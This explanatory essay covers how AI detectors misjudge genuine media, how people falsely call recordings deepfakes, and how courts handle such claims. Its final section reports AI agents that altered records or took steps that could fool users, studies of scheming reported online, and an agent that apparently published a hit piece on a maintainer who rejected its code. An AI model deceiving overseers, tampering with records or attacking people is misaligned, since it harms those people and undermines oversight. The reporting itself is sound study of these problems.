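For genuine evidence, the relevant measure of a detection tool is its false-positive rate, the share of genuine items it labels AI-generated. In *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this rate for 24 systems, using 638 genuine photographs. The photographs covered subjects similar to those of 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images from news reports, fact-checks and social media. The systems included dedicated image detectors, language models trained for forensic work and general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots.

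The false-positive rates ranged from 1.4% to 49.5%. General-purpose models averaged 5.6%, dedicated image detectors 11.6% and forensic language models 17.8%. The last two columns of the table apply the measured rates to 1,000 pictures, 50 of them AI-made.

| System | Genuine photos flagged | AI images caught | Fakes flagged in 1,000 pictures | Genuine photos flagged in 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
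| Gemini 3.8 Flash (general-purpose) | 1.6% | 60% | 30 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (general-purpose) | 1.7% | 41% | 20 | 16 |
| MiniMax-M3 (general-purpose) | 16.6% | 62% | 31 | 158 |
| B-Free (image detector) | 3.1% | 36% | 18 | 30 |
| CO-SPY (image detector) | 26.5% | 34% | 17 | 252 |
| FakeVLM (forensic) | 49.5% | 67% | 33 | 471 |

FakeVLM caught more fakes than any other system, but in this example more than nine out of ten pictures it flagged as AI-made would be genuine. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most accurate system overall, the share would be a third. Both shares would be lower among pictures that someone already had good reason to suspect, since more of those would be fakes.

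The genuine photographs in this benchmark were mostly credited press and archive pictures, so the rates may not hold for a bystander's blurry screenshot. Li and colleagues tested older models on degraded images and found more false alarms. OpenAI's GPT-4o flagged 7% of original real images as fake, 10% after repeated sharing, and 23% after someone had printed, displayed or projected them and captured them again. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 5% of the originals and 15% of the recaptured images, but its rate didn't rise after sharing.

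Degradation can also make fakes harder to detect. Most of the specialised detectors that Li and colleagues tested missed more AI images after the images had been shared. *Déjà VAE* (2026) reports that one resize and re-save, or a mild blur, lowered trained detectors' scores by 19 to 27 points. It also warns that a false accusation can harm a real person.

Video is harder still. On the crisis videos, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled 25% to 28% of the real ones fake and caught only slightly more than half of the generated ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 labelled fewer than 1% of the real videos fake, but it also caught fewer than 5% of the generated ones. It called nearly every video real, so that label was almost no evidence that a video was genuine. Both models received 16 still frames from each video, without sound.

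The wording of a question can change whether a chatbot calls a genuine video fake. A small version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 model called 81% of the real videos fake when Liang and colleagues asked it for a plain verdict, but only 5% when they asked it to score five aspects of the video first. Someone who wants to discredit a genuine video could keep rewording the question until a chatbot calls the video fake.

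Some detectors rely on cues unrelated to the picture. Skyra, a model trained to detect AI-generated video, normally receives each frame along with its time in the video. With these times, one version flagged 16% of the real videos as fake. When Liang and colleagues replaced the times with frame numbers and kept the images the same, it flagged about half of them. They traced the likely cause to a collection of labelled videos in which generated clips often ended at exactly five seconds, so the model may have learned to associate clip length with fakery. Adding a made-up news badge made the specialised video models, as a group, more likely to classify both real and generated videos as real.

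Politicians and writers have both disputed the results of AI detection tools. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, reported in October 2026 that a Google tool had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although those who posted them denied it. Google then updated the tool. The denials don't prove that the images were untouched, and five cases are too few to estimate an error rate. In *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, Johnston (2026) describes editors who screen submissions with imperfect text detectors and writers who say the detectors wrongly flagged their work as AI-generated.

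A detector that wrongly labels genuine material as fake may do more damage than a viewer who makes the same mistake, because its verdict looks like independent support for a denial. Three of the four viewers LeeYouk interviewed wanted evidence that a detector was reliable before they would trust it.

### Why trust surveys can't settle the question

Pfänder and Altay describe trust in the news as low and declining around the world. Synthetic media might contribute to this decline by making people disbelieve genuine evidence, but distrust was already growing when Chesney and Citron first wrote about the liar's dividend, before most people had access to image generators.

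The scepticism in the meta-analysis also largely predates today's generators. Pfänder and Altay searched the literature in March 2023 and again a year later, and very few of the studies used false news written by AI. They mention other possible reasons for scepticism, including populist leaders' attacks on journalists and people's lower trust in news on social media. A decline in trust after 2022 could be the continuation of a trend that these causes had already started.

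The effects found in experiments are also small enough for a poll to miss. The German newspaper's quiz lowered trust by at most about 0.1 standard deviations. If about half of the public says it trusts the news, that fall would lower the figure by about 4 percentage points. Two polls of 1,000 people each can differ by that much by chance. Larger polls, or several years of them, could detect such a fall but couldn't show what caused it.

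Steady trust in the news wouldn't rule out harm either, because people might stop believing clips from strangers while relying more on a newspaper they know. Heavy readers in the German experiment similarly visited the newspaper more often after the quiz. To detect such a shift, a survey would have to ask the same people repeatedly about photographs and videos from different kinds of source.

Even a survey of that kind would have trouble separating cause from effect. It could show whether people who see more fakes, or more warnings about them, become more distrustful. But people who already distrust the media may pay more attention to stories about deepfakes and be quicker to decide that something they have seen is one.

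## Genuine recordings called fake in politics, war and court

Individual cases can sometimes show who gains when people stop believing recordings, which surveys can't do. One of the earliest is from Gabon, where President Ali Bongo had a stroke in October 2018 and rarely appeared in public for the next two months. His government then released a video of his New Year's address, in which his face looked stiff, and political opponents suggested that it was a deepfake. On 7 January 2019, soldiers seized the state radio station and announced a coup, which failed within hours. Forensic analysts later found no sign of manipulation in the video, and a stroke could explain how Bongo looked.

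The soldiers' leader said on the radio that the address had deepened doubts about Bongo's ability to govern, which sounds like a judgement about a real and visibly ill man. The case is therefore weak evidence that disbelief in the video caused the coup, though people often retell it that way. It does show that people may reject a genuine video if it looks odd and comes from a government that has been secretive. It isn't a liar's dividend in the usual sense, because the man in the video wanted people to believe it.

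### Politicians who deny and viewers who doubt

A case from Ghana is closer to what Chesney and Citron had in mind. During the country's elections, a vice-presidential candidate claimed that someone had doctored a recording of his campaign speech. The recording was authentic, according to WITNESS's *Public Comment on the Role of Generative AI in Elections* (2026). WITNESS is a human rights organisation that runs the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, a group of forensic experts who check suspicious media for journalists and fact-checkers. Unless the candidate had forgotten what he said, he was lying. WITNESS gives no evidence on whether voters believed him.

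The same comment describes a video of Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu in a coffee shop. It went viral in March 2026, and many people online dismissed it as a deepfake. WITNESS found no evidence of manipulation and says the available indicators confirmed the video was real. The doubt came from viewers, as it did with the Pretti footage, and the video showed nothing incriminating. Many of the doubters were probably sincere, though some may have had political reasons to spread the claim.

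Innocent behaviour can lead to sincere doubt. Sam Gregory, the executive director of WITNESS, gave two examples in WITNESS's *IFRC World Disasters Report 2026* (2026). In the first, someone makes an AI meme about a protest, other people share it as real, and viewers who recognise it as fake conclude that the protest never happened. In the second, someone uses AI to sharpen a genuine picture without meaning to deceive anyone, and a detection tool flags it. People who dislike the picture then dishonestly use the result to dismiss it.

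People who try hard to spot fakes can also mistake genuine media for fakes. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) examines r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum whose members judge together whether images and videos are AI-made, and reports that they are systematically biased towards calling real media AI-made. The paper also warns that publicising this bias could give people another way to cast doubt on authentic media, by saying that the crowd is often wrong.

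An accusation of fakery can also fail without anyone showing that the accuser lied. In October 2026, an Oregon news outlet ran the headline "Deepfake of Washington County Candidate Goes Viral Nationwide." Democrats in the state had condemned the supposed deepfake, but the evidence then collapsed, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Oregon Democrats decried a deepfake — then the evidence fell apart* (2026). They may have believed their claim, and the headline probably made it more persuasive, because readers expect a news outlet to check an accusation before reporting it as fact.

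Some denials look like claims of fakery but don't dispute that the evidence is genuine. In February 2026 a Tomahawk cruise missile hit an elementary school in Iran and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Trump initially suggested that another country might have fired it, as CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026) recounts, and Iran released video as evidence that the missile was American. Trump accepted that a Tomahawk was involved and disputed only whose it was. A politician could have made the same excuse before deepfakes existed, so counting it as a liar's dividend would exaggerate the effect of synthetic media.

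### Real riots and fabricated pictures in France

Protests over living costs and education in France turned into widespread rioting and looting on 17 October 2026. Trump blamed Muslim migrants, without evidence, and urged President Emmanuel Macron to close the country's borders. On 21 October, Macron accused foreign leaders of exploiting the unrest and said, "We've seen AI-generated images depicting scenes that never actually happened in France." The Associated Press noted that he didn't say which images he meant or how he knew they were false, in a report published by ABC News as *Macron blasts 'stupid' claims by Trump, others blaming Muslims migrants for riots* (2026).

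Macron was right that such images existed. Two days before he spoke, Full Fact's *Viral image of protesters waving Palestinian flags outside the Eiffel Tower* (2026) had identified one by its SynthID, an invisible watermark that some AI image generators add. Lee and Summers, in *Fake footage of French riots spreads online*, later examined a video, viewed more than six million times on X, of "illegal migrants" hanging Palestinian and Jordanian flags on the tower. Meta's identification tool found signs of AI in it, and the people on the top platform were too large compared with those in genuine photographs. The Australian news agency that published their check had also found AI-generated pictures of Paris burning and of an elderly couple whom rioters had supposedly stripped and robbed.

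Other clips were genuine but didn't show France. A video of people looting a sports shop came from a Nike store in Los Angeles in November 2023. Another, supposedly showing looted goods on sale, came from Madrid and was posted on 12 October, five days before the riots. Neither clip was AI-generated, but both had false captions. People use "fake" for both miscaptioned and AI-generated video, so a viewer who hears that the Nike video is fake may conclude that AI made it and become more suspicious of video in general.

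Plenty of the riot footage was real. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that Reuters documented fires and clashes with the police, and that Le Monde described livestreamed looting alongside the fabricated pictures. It also argues that Macron's vague accusation could cast doubt on much more than he meant to challenge, and that people can't check a claim about unnamed images.

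This objection seems right, even though Macron told the truth. A viewer who hears only that AI images of the riots are circulating has reason to think any clip of the riots is more likely to be fake, including clips of burning cars that Reuters also photographed. By naming the picture that Full Fact had already checked, Macron could have lowered belief in that picture alone. There is no sign that he wanted to discredit genuine footage, but a president who did could have used the same sentence.

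### Counting the genuine items among suspected deepfakes

Most collections of cases contain only fakes, so they can't show how often people reject genuine material. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026), for example, analyses 112 pieces of AI-generated or AI-altered content that circulated between January 2025 and March 2026. It would exclude a genuine video that people wrongly called AI.

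In about a third of the cases that people submit to WITNESS's Rapid Response Force, the material is authentic and someone has falsely labelled it AI-generated. The organisation attributes these labels to "political actors or confused audiences". In March 2026, Gregory described the same third as cases of the liar's dividend or plausible deniability, which suggests deliberate denial. Nobody has published a breakdown, so the figure doesn't show how many of the accusers were lying rather than mistaken.

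It's also unclear which set of cases the third refers to. The public comment refers to submitted cases, but a separate WITNESS summary refers to analysed ones. WITNESS's *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection* reports that 36% of the cases the Force analysed gave no reliable result, because of poor media quality or unsuitable training data. If that rate applied to the same set of cases, and a third of the whole set were authentic, then about half of the cases with a clear answer would be authentic. If the third refers only to cases with a clear answer, about 21% of the whole set would be known to be authentic.

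Either way, the figure is a poor measure of how often people doubt genuine recordings in general. Journalists send the Force only material that somebody already suspects, which leaves out genuine videos that everyone believes and fakes that nobody questions. They can also settle easy cases themselves. WITNESS's *Expression of interest* says that the Force takes on "some of the most difficult" cases. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reported that in the pilot about 40 experts looked at dozens of clips and picked six high-impact ones for deeper investigation.

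This selection can hide large differences in how often people call genuine recordings fake. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10,000 genuine political recordings circulate in one country and people wrongly call 1% of them fake. In a second country, only 1,000 circulate and people wrongly call 10% of them fake. If journalists in each country submit all 100 disputed genuine recordings along with 200 fakes, a third of the cases are authentic in both countries, even though a genuine recording is ten times as likely to be called fake in the second.

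The WITNESS figure does show that real recordings wrongly called fake make up a substantial part of the work of people who check suspected deepfakes. It's also useful to a journalist who has just received a disputed recording, because the figure comes from the same kind of selected material. A politician's claim that a recording is fake is worth checking, and in a large minority of such disputes the recording will turn out to be real.

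Wojciak and anlen (2025) of WITNESS write in *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* that false labelling of authentic content is rising even faster than AI manipulation. Their impression carries some weight because they work on these cases, but they give no yearly counts. A rise in submissions could also come from journalists learning that the Force exists.

### What it takes to confirm a recording

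Proving that a recording is authentic is usually harder than showing that it's fake. One impossible shadow or a surviving watermark may expose a fake, but a genuine file has no single mark that rules out every kind of manipulation. Wojciak and anlen say that establishing authenticity takes deeper technical analysis, several methods of verification and knowledge of the local context.

A case from Bolivia shows that authenticating a recording can be harder than dismissing it as AI. A leaked audio file seemed to capture the former president Evo Morales planning on WhatsApp to disrupt the 2025 elections. The Force received only a recording of the file being played on another device, and re-recording removes much of what detectors look for. A native Spanish-speaking linguist identified speech rhythms and grammatical features that helped to confirm the recording was authentic.

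Experts can't always establish whether a disputed recording is genuine. Digital Watch's *Deepfakes for good or bad?* summarises a talk in which Gregory described three cases. In the first, a politician called a voter gullible and encouraged lying to them, and the recording proved real. In the second, a politician dismissed a set of recordings as AI, but they were also real. The third was a walkie-talkie conversation in which a military leader called for bombing civilians, and the experts couldn't establish whether it was genuine. If it was, a possible war crime lost its most direct evidence without the leader having to prove anything.

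Even a successful check may come too late. According to an account reposted by the UCLA Faculty Association (2026), the digital forensics expert Hany Farid told an audience that the half-life of an average social media post is less than 90 seconds and that "within 20 minutes, the whole ballgame's basically over". By the time Farid finished an analysis, people had often already accepted a fake or begun to doubt a fact.

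War makes checking harder still, because investigators depend on comparing one recording with others. Alison Killing of the Financial Times says that far less open-source footage comes out of Iran and Gaza than came out of Syria and Ukraine, according to interviews summarised in *When seeing is no longer believing* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Planet Labs also stopped releasing daily satellite images of the Middle East in April 2026. In the earlier bribery example, the doubtful viewer needed a second independent video to be convinced. With only one video, that viewer would stay unsure even if the person who filmed it were honest.

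### Disputing a recording in an American court

In public argument, a person can say "that's AI" and leave others to check, but a judge can demand more. Tesla's lawyers found this in a case over the death of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer whose Tesla crashed in 2018 while Autopilot was on. His family wanted to question Elon Musk about a 2016 interview in which he had said that Tesla's cars could already drive more safely than a person. Tesla said Musk couldn't remember the details and argued that he, like many public figures, was the subject of many deepfakes.

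The argument didn't amount to a claim that this interview was fake. Judge Evette Pennypacker objected that it would let famous people say whatever they liked in public and then avoid responsibility by saying the recording might be a deepfake. In April 2023 she tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions under oath for up to three hours. Questioning under oath is an effective response to a vague denial because the witness has to say whether he made the statement and may face prosecution if he lies. The case settled a year later, before trial.

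Lawyers for Guy Reffitt and Joshua Doolin, who were tried over the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, similarly suggested that someone could have created or manipulated the videos that showed the two men there. Both were convicted, Reffitt by a jury and Doolin by a judge. In Reffitt's case, the prosecution also had testimony that faked videos would not explain. His son, who had secretly recorded him talking about the attack, testified against him, as did a man who had travelled to Washington with him.

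Four court rejections of the deepfake defence would be more reassuring than two, but even four would be a selected sample. A recording reaches court only if somebody thinks it is worth bringing, and most disputes end in settlements or plea deals. A prosecutor who expects a jury to doubt the only video of a crime might drop the case, and no court record would show that doubt about deepfakes had played a part.

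In US federal courts, a party that wants to use a recording must first authenticate it under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The standard is low. The party needs enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the recording is what the party says it is, and testimony from someone who was there can be enough. The other side can still argue that the recording is fake, and the jury decides how much weight to give it.

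The committee of judges and lawyers that drafts these rules has considered a stricter test for suspected deepfakes. Under its draft Rule 901(c), a party who says that AI fabricated an item would first have to produce enough evidence to support that finding, and pointing out that deepfakes exist would not be enough. If it does, the other side would have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than the present one. In 2025 the committee decided to keep this draft in reserve, partly because few such disputes had reached the courts.

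Another proposal, Rule 707, was open for public comment from August 2025 to February 2026. It would apply the reliability tests for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence that a party presents without an expert, such as an AI program's analysis of a crash. It covers acknowledged AI output and leaves disputes over suspected deepfakes to Rule 901. A rule published in August 2025 cannot take effect before December 2027, so federal courts were still using the old standard at the end of 2026.

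### "Synthetic doubt" at the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court tries people for war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide, often using witnesses' phone footage as evidence. Its 2017 arrest warrant for the Libyan commander Mahmoud al-Werfalli drew on videos from social media. In *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, Dashti (2026) asks how the court's judges should respond when someone says such a video may be AI-generated.

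Dashti calls this kind of objection "synthetic doubt", meaning any argument that judges should discount, exclude, test or delay a piece of digital evidence because it might be synthetic. The term is broader than the liar's dividend, which exists only if the evidence is genuine and the denial false. Judges usually have to decide how closely to examine a video before they know whether it's genuine, so they need a procedure that works in either case.

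The objection can help someone even if the judges reject it. A commander recorded giving an unlawful order may say that someone cloned the voice. The prosecution then has to look for the original file, platform records and an expert, which delays the trial. Dashti notes that raising the objection costs far less than answering it. The costs can also hurt the accused, since a defence team may be unable to afford an examination of a recording that really is suspicious.

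Dashti proposes three stages. First, the party that offers the evidence gives a basic account of where it came from and why it's authentic. Next, anyone who wants a closer examination has to give a concrete reason specific to that item, such as a mismatch between the sound and lip movements, or an earlier upload that shows a different uniform. Finally, the judges review the evidence in proportion to the problem, which might mean asking for the original file or appointing an expert.

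The second stage, which requires the accused to explain why a video might be fake, seems to conflict with the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the court. Article 66 requires the prosecution to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and Article 67 bars placing any "onus of rebuttal" on the accused. Dashti answers that the accused doesn't have to prove anything, because giving a reason only starts an extra review. If the accused gives no reason, the prosecution still has to prove its case, and the judges can still decide that the video deserves little weight.

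This answer holds if someone who has no expert and has never seen the original file can meet the threshold. The American draft seems more demanding, because it requires evidence that could support a finding of fabrication. That may be acceptable in a lawsuit between two companies but harder to defend in a criminal trial. A very low threshold is also a problem, because almost any video from a war zone has some gap in its history. Messaging apps remove metadata, and platforms delete violent footage before investigators can save it. An accused commander could cite any of these gaps as a concrete reason to doubt the footage.

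Dashti separates synthetic doubt from reasonable doubt. Judges may find one video unreliable and still convict on the rest of the evidence, or accept every video and acquit because none shows who gave the order. Dashti tests this proposed framework on invented scenarios because the court had not yet ruled on a deepfake objection.

### How well people and AI systems judge photographic evidence

Judges and jurors can't rely on their eyes alone to tell whether a photograph is genuine. For *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) collected 200 authentic photographs of the kind people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food, receipts and parcels on doorsteps. They excluded polished studio shots and included blurry and badly framed ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o described each photograph in detail, and six image generators each made a matching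 picture from the description, producing 1,200 synthetic images in total.

The researchers showed these images to 136 people without legal training, who were right 64.8% of the time. On pictures from the two strongest generators, their accuracy was 48.5% and 51.0%, no better than guessing. A whole dispute may depend on a crack in a phone screen, but a photograph of the crack gives viewers far fewer clues to its authenticity than a face or a voice would.

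Four general-purpose AI models given the same test never called an authentic photograph synthetic, but they missed most of the fakes from the harder generators. On average, they caught only 5.9% of the fakes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image. Someone who falsely called one of these genuine photographs a fake would have got no support from the models, but might have got it from some of the detectors that Yu and colleagues tested, which flagged up to half of genuine pictures.

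The models were also little help in showing that a genuine photograph was authentic. If a model calls every authentic photograph real and also calls 94.1% of these fakes real, a verdict of "real" multiplies the odds that a photograph is authentic by only 1.06, which raises a 50% chance to about 51.5%. Asking all four models adds little, because their errors were strongly correlated. Human errors were largely unrelated to those of the models, so a person and a model together can catch fakes that either would miss alone.

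Tan and colleagues conclude that courts should treat visual evidence as "inherently contestable" and combine trained reviewers, AI screening and provenance records. Combining these checks makes sense, but the principle of contestability needs a limit like Dashti's. If a party can contest any photograph without giving a reason, an honest tenant with one picture of a leaking ceiling may lose to a landlord who says AI could have made it. This matters most in small disputes, because nobody will pay an expert several thousand dollars to examine a photograph of $60 shoes. Tan and colleagues cite reports of customers who used altered pictures of damaged goods to get refunds, and of platforms that could not tell which pictures were real.

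### Corroboration, custody records and penalties

Courts can avoid some of these weaknesses by requiring separate pieces of evidence to agree. Scotland still generally bars prosecutors from proving the crucial facts of a crime by one witness's testimony alone. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (Ali, 2026) cites this rule and applies the same idea to detection tools. Ali ran four detectors and a check for OpenAI's SynthID watermark on 200 images made with GPT-Image-2 and 200 genuine photographs, then counted how many of the five had to agree before calling an image fake. The last column of the table is calculated from these results.

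| Tools that must agree | AI images flagged | Genuine photographs flagged | How much a flag multiplies the odds that an image is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 98% | 28% | 3.5 |
| At least two | 91.5% | 2% | 46 |
| At least three | 69% | 0 of 200 | 38 or more |

Requiring a second tool to agree removed most of the false accusations and missed few additional fakes. This works because the tools often made different mistakes, whereas the four models in the study by Tan and colleagues mostly made the same ones. The last row gives "38 or more" because a tool with a true error rate of up to about 1.8% could make no errors in 200 photographs. All the genuine photographs dated from 2004 to 2014, before phones processed pictures heavily, so current photographs might produce more false alarms.

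Corroboration is more powerful when it comes from outside the video itself. In the bribery example, a video surrounded by convincing fakes only doubled the odds of the mayor's guilt, which left a doubtful viewer 18% sure of it. Suppose investigators also find a bank transfer and a witness, each ten times as likely to turn up if the mayor took the bribe. If the three pieces of evidence are independent, the viewer should now be 96% sure. A court can gather such evidence by ordering a bank to hand over records and a witness to appear, while someone scrolling through a feed usually has only the video.

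Custody records can help show that nobody has altered a file since investigators collected it. They can include a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and a log of everyone who has handled it. But they don't cover what happened before collection. As Dashti points out, a wholly synthetic video can have a perfect record from the moment someone uploads it. Evidence of what happened earlier has to come from the person who filmed the event or from a second camera that recorded the same street.

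A missing record should carry little weight against a witness who used an ordinary phone. In one Georgian case, somebody blurred parts of a genuine video and drew a red circle around a key area before it became evidence against protesters, and a detection tool flagged the edited video as AI. The Force's experts explained that these were standard edits to draw attention to part of the picture. An unedited original would probably have avoided the dispute. The case also shows that a false label can benefit people with little power as well as powerful people.

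Penalties give people in court a reason to be honest that politicians rarely have. In 2025, a California court threw out an AI-generated video presented as footage of a real witness and punished the side that submitted it. A witness who swears that a genuine recording is fake also risks prosecution for perjury. A lawyer who says only that a recording could be fake faces much less risk, since that is true of almost any recording. Before anyone can be punished for such a suggestion, a judge has to require a definite claim, as Pennypacker did when she ordered Musk to testify.

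## Disputed evidence of AI failures

A judge can order the person on a recording to testify about it, but people investigating whether an AI system has misbehaved rarely have that power. Most of their evidence is text, such as a user's conversation with a chatbot or a list of the commands run by an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with software tools). Anyone can fake a chatbot's answer by editing the page in a web browser and taking a screenshot. In the experiments on false denials, politicians gained more by disputing written reports than by disputing video, so a company might also benefit from falsely calling a transcript fake.

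### Who can fake the evidence and who can check it

Evidence of AI failure is any record that an AI system behaved harmfully or against the intentions of its developer or user. The table covers the main kinds.

| Evidence | Who could fake it | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' logs and system reports | The developer, or an agent that can write to the logs | Outsiders with access to the logs, and anyone the system harmed |
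| Outside tests | The tester | The developer, from its logs, and other testers who repeat the test |
| Users' transcripts and screenshots | Any user | The developer, from its logs |
| Recordings of physical systems, such as driverless cars | Anyone with a video generator | The operator, from sensor data, and witnesses or other cameras |
| Incident reports required by law | The developer, mainly by leaving things out | A regulator that can see the logs |

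Often only the company embarrassed by a screenshot can prove that the screenshot is genuine, and the company has little reason to do so. Some chatbots avoid this problem by letting users share a link to a saved conversation. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, write that nobody can doctor such a link. A link also usually shows more of the conversation than a screenshot does, so readers can see whether the user asked for the alarming answer. But links cover only chatbot conversations, and agents do much of their work elsewhere.

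System cards describe how a developer tested a model. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covers pre-release safety tests and whether the models showed signs of pursuing unintended goals. Outsiders can try to repeat some of these tests on the released models, but they have to trust the company about the rest.

Agents might also corrupt the evidence. Anthropic has published case studies of agents that altered records or mislabelled transcripts. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, includes five incidents in which an agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent managed to disable a monitor or erase evidence from its logs in any of the incidents, so routine monitoring could have caught them all.

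Some laws now require developers to report failures. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours from January 2027. Shaffer Shane and colleagues report that the EU's AI Act sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for serious incidents, and they argue that an emergency response may need information within hours. Companies have little reason to invent failures of their own products, so the main risk is that they leave some out. The state laws apply only to large developers, so they would probably not help establish what an anonymous person's agent did.

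### Faked and genuine screenshots

In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, answers written by a language model, to all US users of its search engine. Screenshots of bizarre answers soon went viral. On 30 May Liz Reid, a Google vice president, replied in a post titled *AI Overviews* that people had shared "a very large number of faked screenshots" but that some of the odd answers were real. One real answer, to the question "How many rocks should I eat?", drew on a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. Some screenshots showed dangerous answers about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant and depression, which Reid said Google had never given.

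Quartz reported as fact that Google's tool had suggested a depressed user jump off the Golden Gate Bridge, then quoted Reid on the faked screenshots. Reid's denial seems to cover that answer. If it does, either Quartz repeated a fake or Google denied a real failure, and an ordinary reader couldn't tell which.

Reid encouraged people who saw such screenshots to run the search themselves, but this was a poor test because Google was already removing bad answers. Business Insider reported that some of the stranger ones had started to disappear after people shared them. Suppose a screenshot had a 50% chance of being real, and Google had removed four in five of the genuine bad answers. A failed search would then lower that chance only to 44%. A Google spokesperson had also told The Verge, in an email quoted by the blog beSpacific, that there were examples that were "doctored or that we couldn't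 reproduce". Those are different findings, since a genuine answer may also be impossible to reproduce.

Google reported that Overviews had violated its content policies on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries on which they appeared, a figure outsiders couldn't verify. It could instead have checked each disputed screenshot against its own records and published the results. However, nothing shows that Google's denials were false, so this isn't an established case of the liar's dividend. Reid also named the topics of some of the fakes and admitted several real errors, which gave readers more information than Macron's remark about unspecified images of the French riots.

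Shaffer Shane and colleagues had to judge screenshots on a much larger scale. They were looking for scheming, defined as the covert pursuit of goals that an AI system's developers or users didn't intend. Between October 2025 and March 2026, they collected 3.39 million posts from X that seemed to discuss AI misbehaviour and included an image or a chat link. A cheap language model discarded about 95% of them. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then gave each of the remaining 183,420 posts a score out of 9. Only 895 scored 5 or more, and these described 698 separate incidents.

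The researchers told the model to choose the lower score when it was unsure between two, and to assume an ordinary error when it doubted that something was scheming. In signal detection terms, this is a strict cut-off. It makes sense for material full of jokes, memes and advertising, but it probably excludes some genuine failures, and nobody knows how many.

To check the scoring, two human experts rated 52 posts. On a weighted kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts' agreement with each other was 0.70 and the model's agreement with their consensus was 0.77. The model therefore rated posts much as the experts did, but this doesn't show that it could recognise a forgery, because a fake that fooled both experts and the model would count as agreement.

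Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold. More convincing fakes could explain part of the rise in incidents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that some reports may be inauthentic and compare their method to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report bad reactions to medicines. Individual Yellow Card reports may also be unreliable, but a large number can still reveal a problem. The comparison is a little generous, because people can gain a large audience by posting a fake screenshot, while patients have nothing to gain by inventing a reaction.

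### Real posts with uncertain authors

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Within days its agents seemed to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion based on crustaceans and declaring humanity obsolete. Some of the most widely shared screenshots showed posts that had never appeared on the site. Other posts were real, but a security flaw let people post as any agent, and owners could tell their agents what to write.

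In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to separate the agents that acted alone from those that people had steered. Moltbook's agents ran on software called OpenClaw, which wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically of four hours or more. Li reasoned that people disrupt this schedule when they prompt an agent at irregular times. The test divides the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. An agent that posts about every four hours, with a standard deviation of one hour, scores 0.25. Li treated scores below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and scores above 1 as a sign of human influence.

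Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% seemed autonomous, 54.8% seemed human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. Li also traced six viral phenomena to the agents that started them, and none of those agents was clearly autonomous. The people who doubted those stories seem to have been largely right, so their doubt was not generalized disbelief.

Timing is only indirect evidence of who wrote a post. An agent may post irregularly because of a technical fault, and a person can write a manifesto for an agent to post on schedule. When Moltbook reopened after a 44-hour shutdown, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This suggests that irregular agents had more attentive owners, but it doesn't show that those owners wrote the posts. Li also looked for signs of human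 involvement in the content, such as advertising, and found no significant link with timing.

A similar dispute followed in February. An agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer, rejected it. A post of about 1,100 words accusing him of gatekeeping then appeared on the agent's website. The post was plainly real. It was evidence of an AI failure if the agent had written it unprompted, but a case of a person using AI for harassment if someone had ordered the attack.

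In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of blog posts, Shambaugh examined the agent's activity on GitHub, where the exchange took place. The agent had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours into that stretch. Its owner later came forward anonymously and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The owner also shared the file that set the agent's personality, which included "Don't stand down" and "Call things out" but no instruction to attack anyone. Shambaugh put the chance that the agent had acted on its own at 75%, that the owner had directed or approved the attack at 20%, and that a person had posed as an AI at 5%.

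The 59-hour record is good evidence against a human impostor, who would have needed to sleep. But it does little to show whether the agent acted alone, because the owner could have sent it a single instruction during that time. Even if Shambaugh could rule out an impostor completely, the chance that the agent acted alone would rise only from 75% to 79%.

The owner's messages to the agent could settle the question, but Shambaugh had no logs beyond the agent's GitHub activity. He noted that the owner might have made up the personality file. The owner had also used models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

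Others expressed very different levels of confidence. Shaffer Shane and colleagues gave the incident 8 out of 9, their highest score, and relied on the owner's file to argue that nobody had designed the agent to behave this way. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI, wrote that the agent "allegedly" published the post. A reader of *Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026), a blog post about the case, objected, "We don't know it is 'autonomous' unless we see the prompt." Shambaugh says without qualification in his introduction that the agent acted autonomously, although he gives a one in four chance that it didn't.

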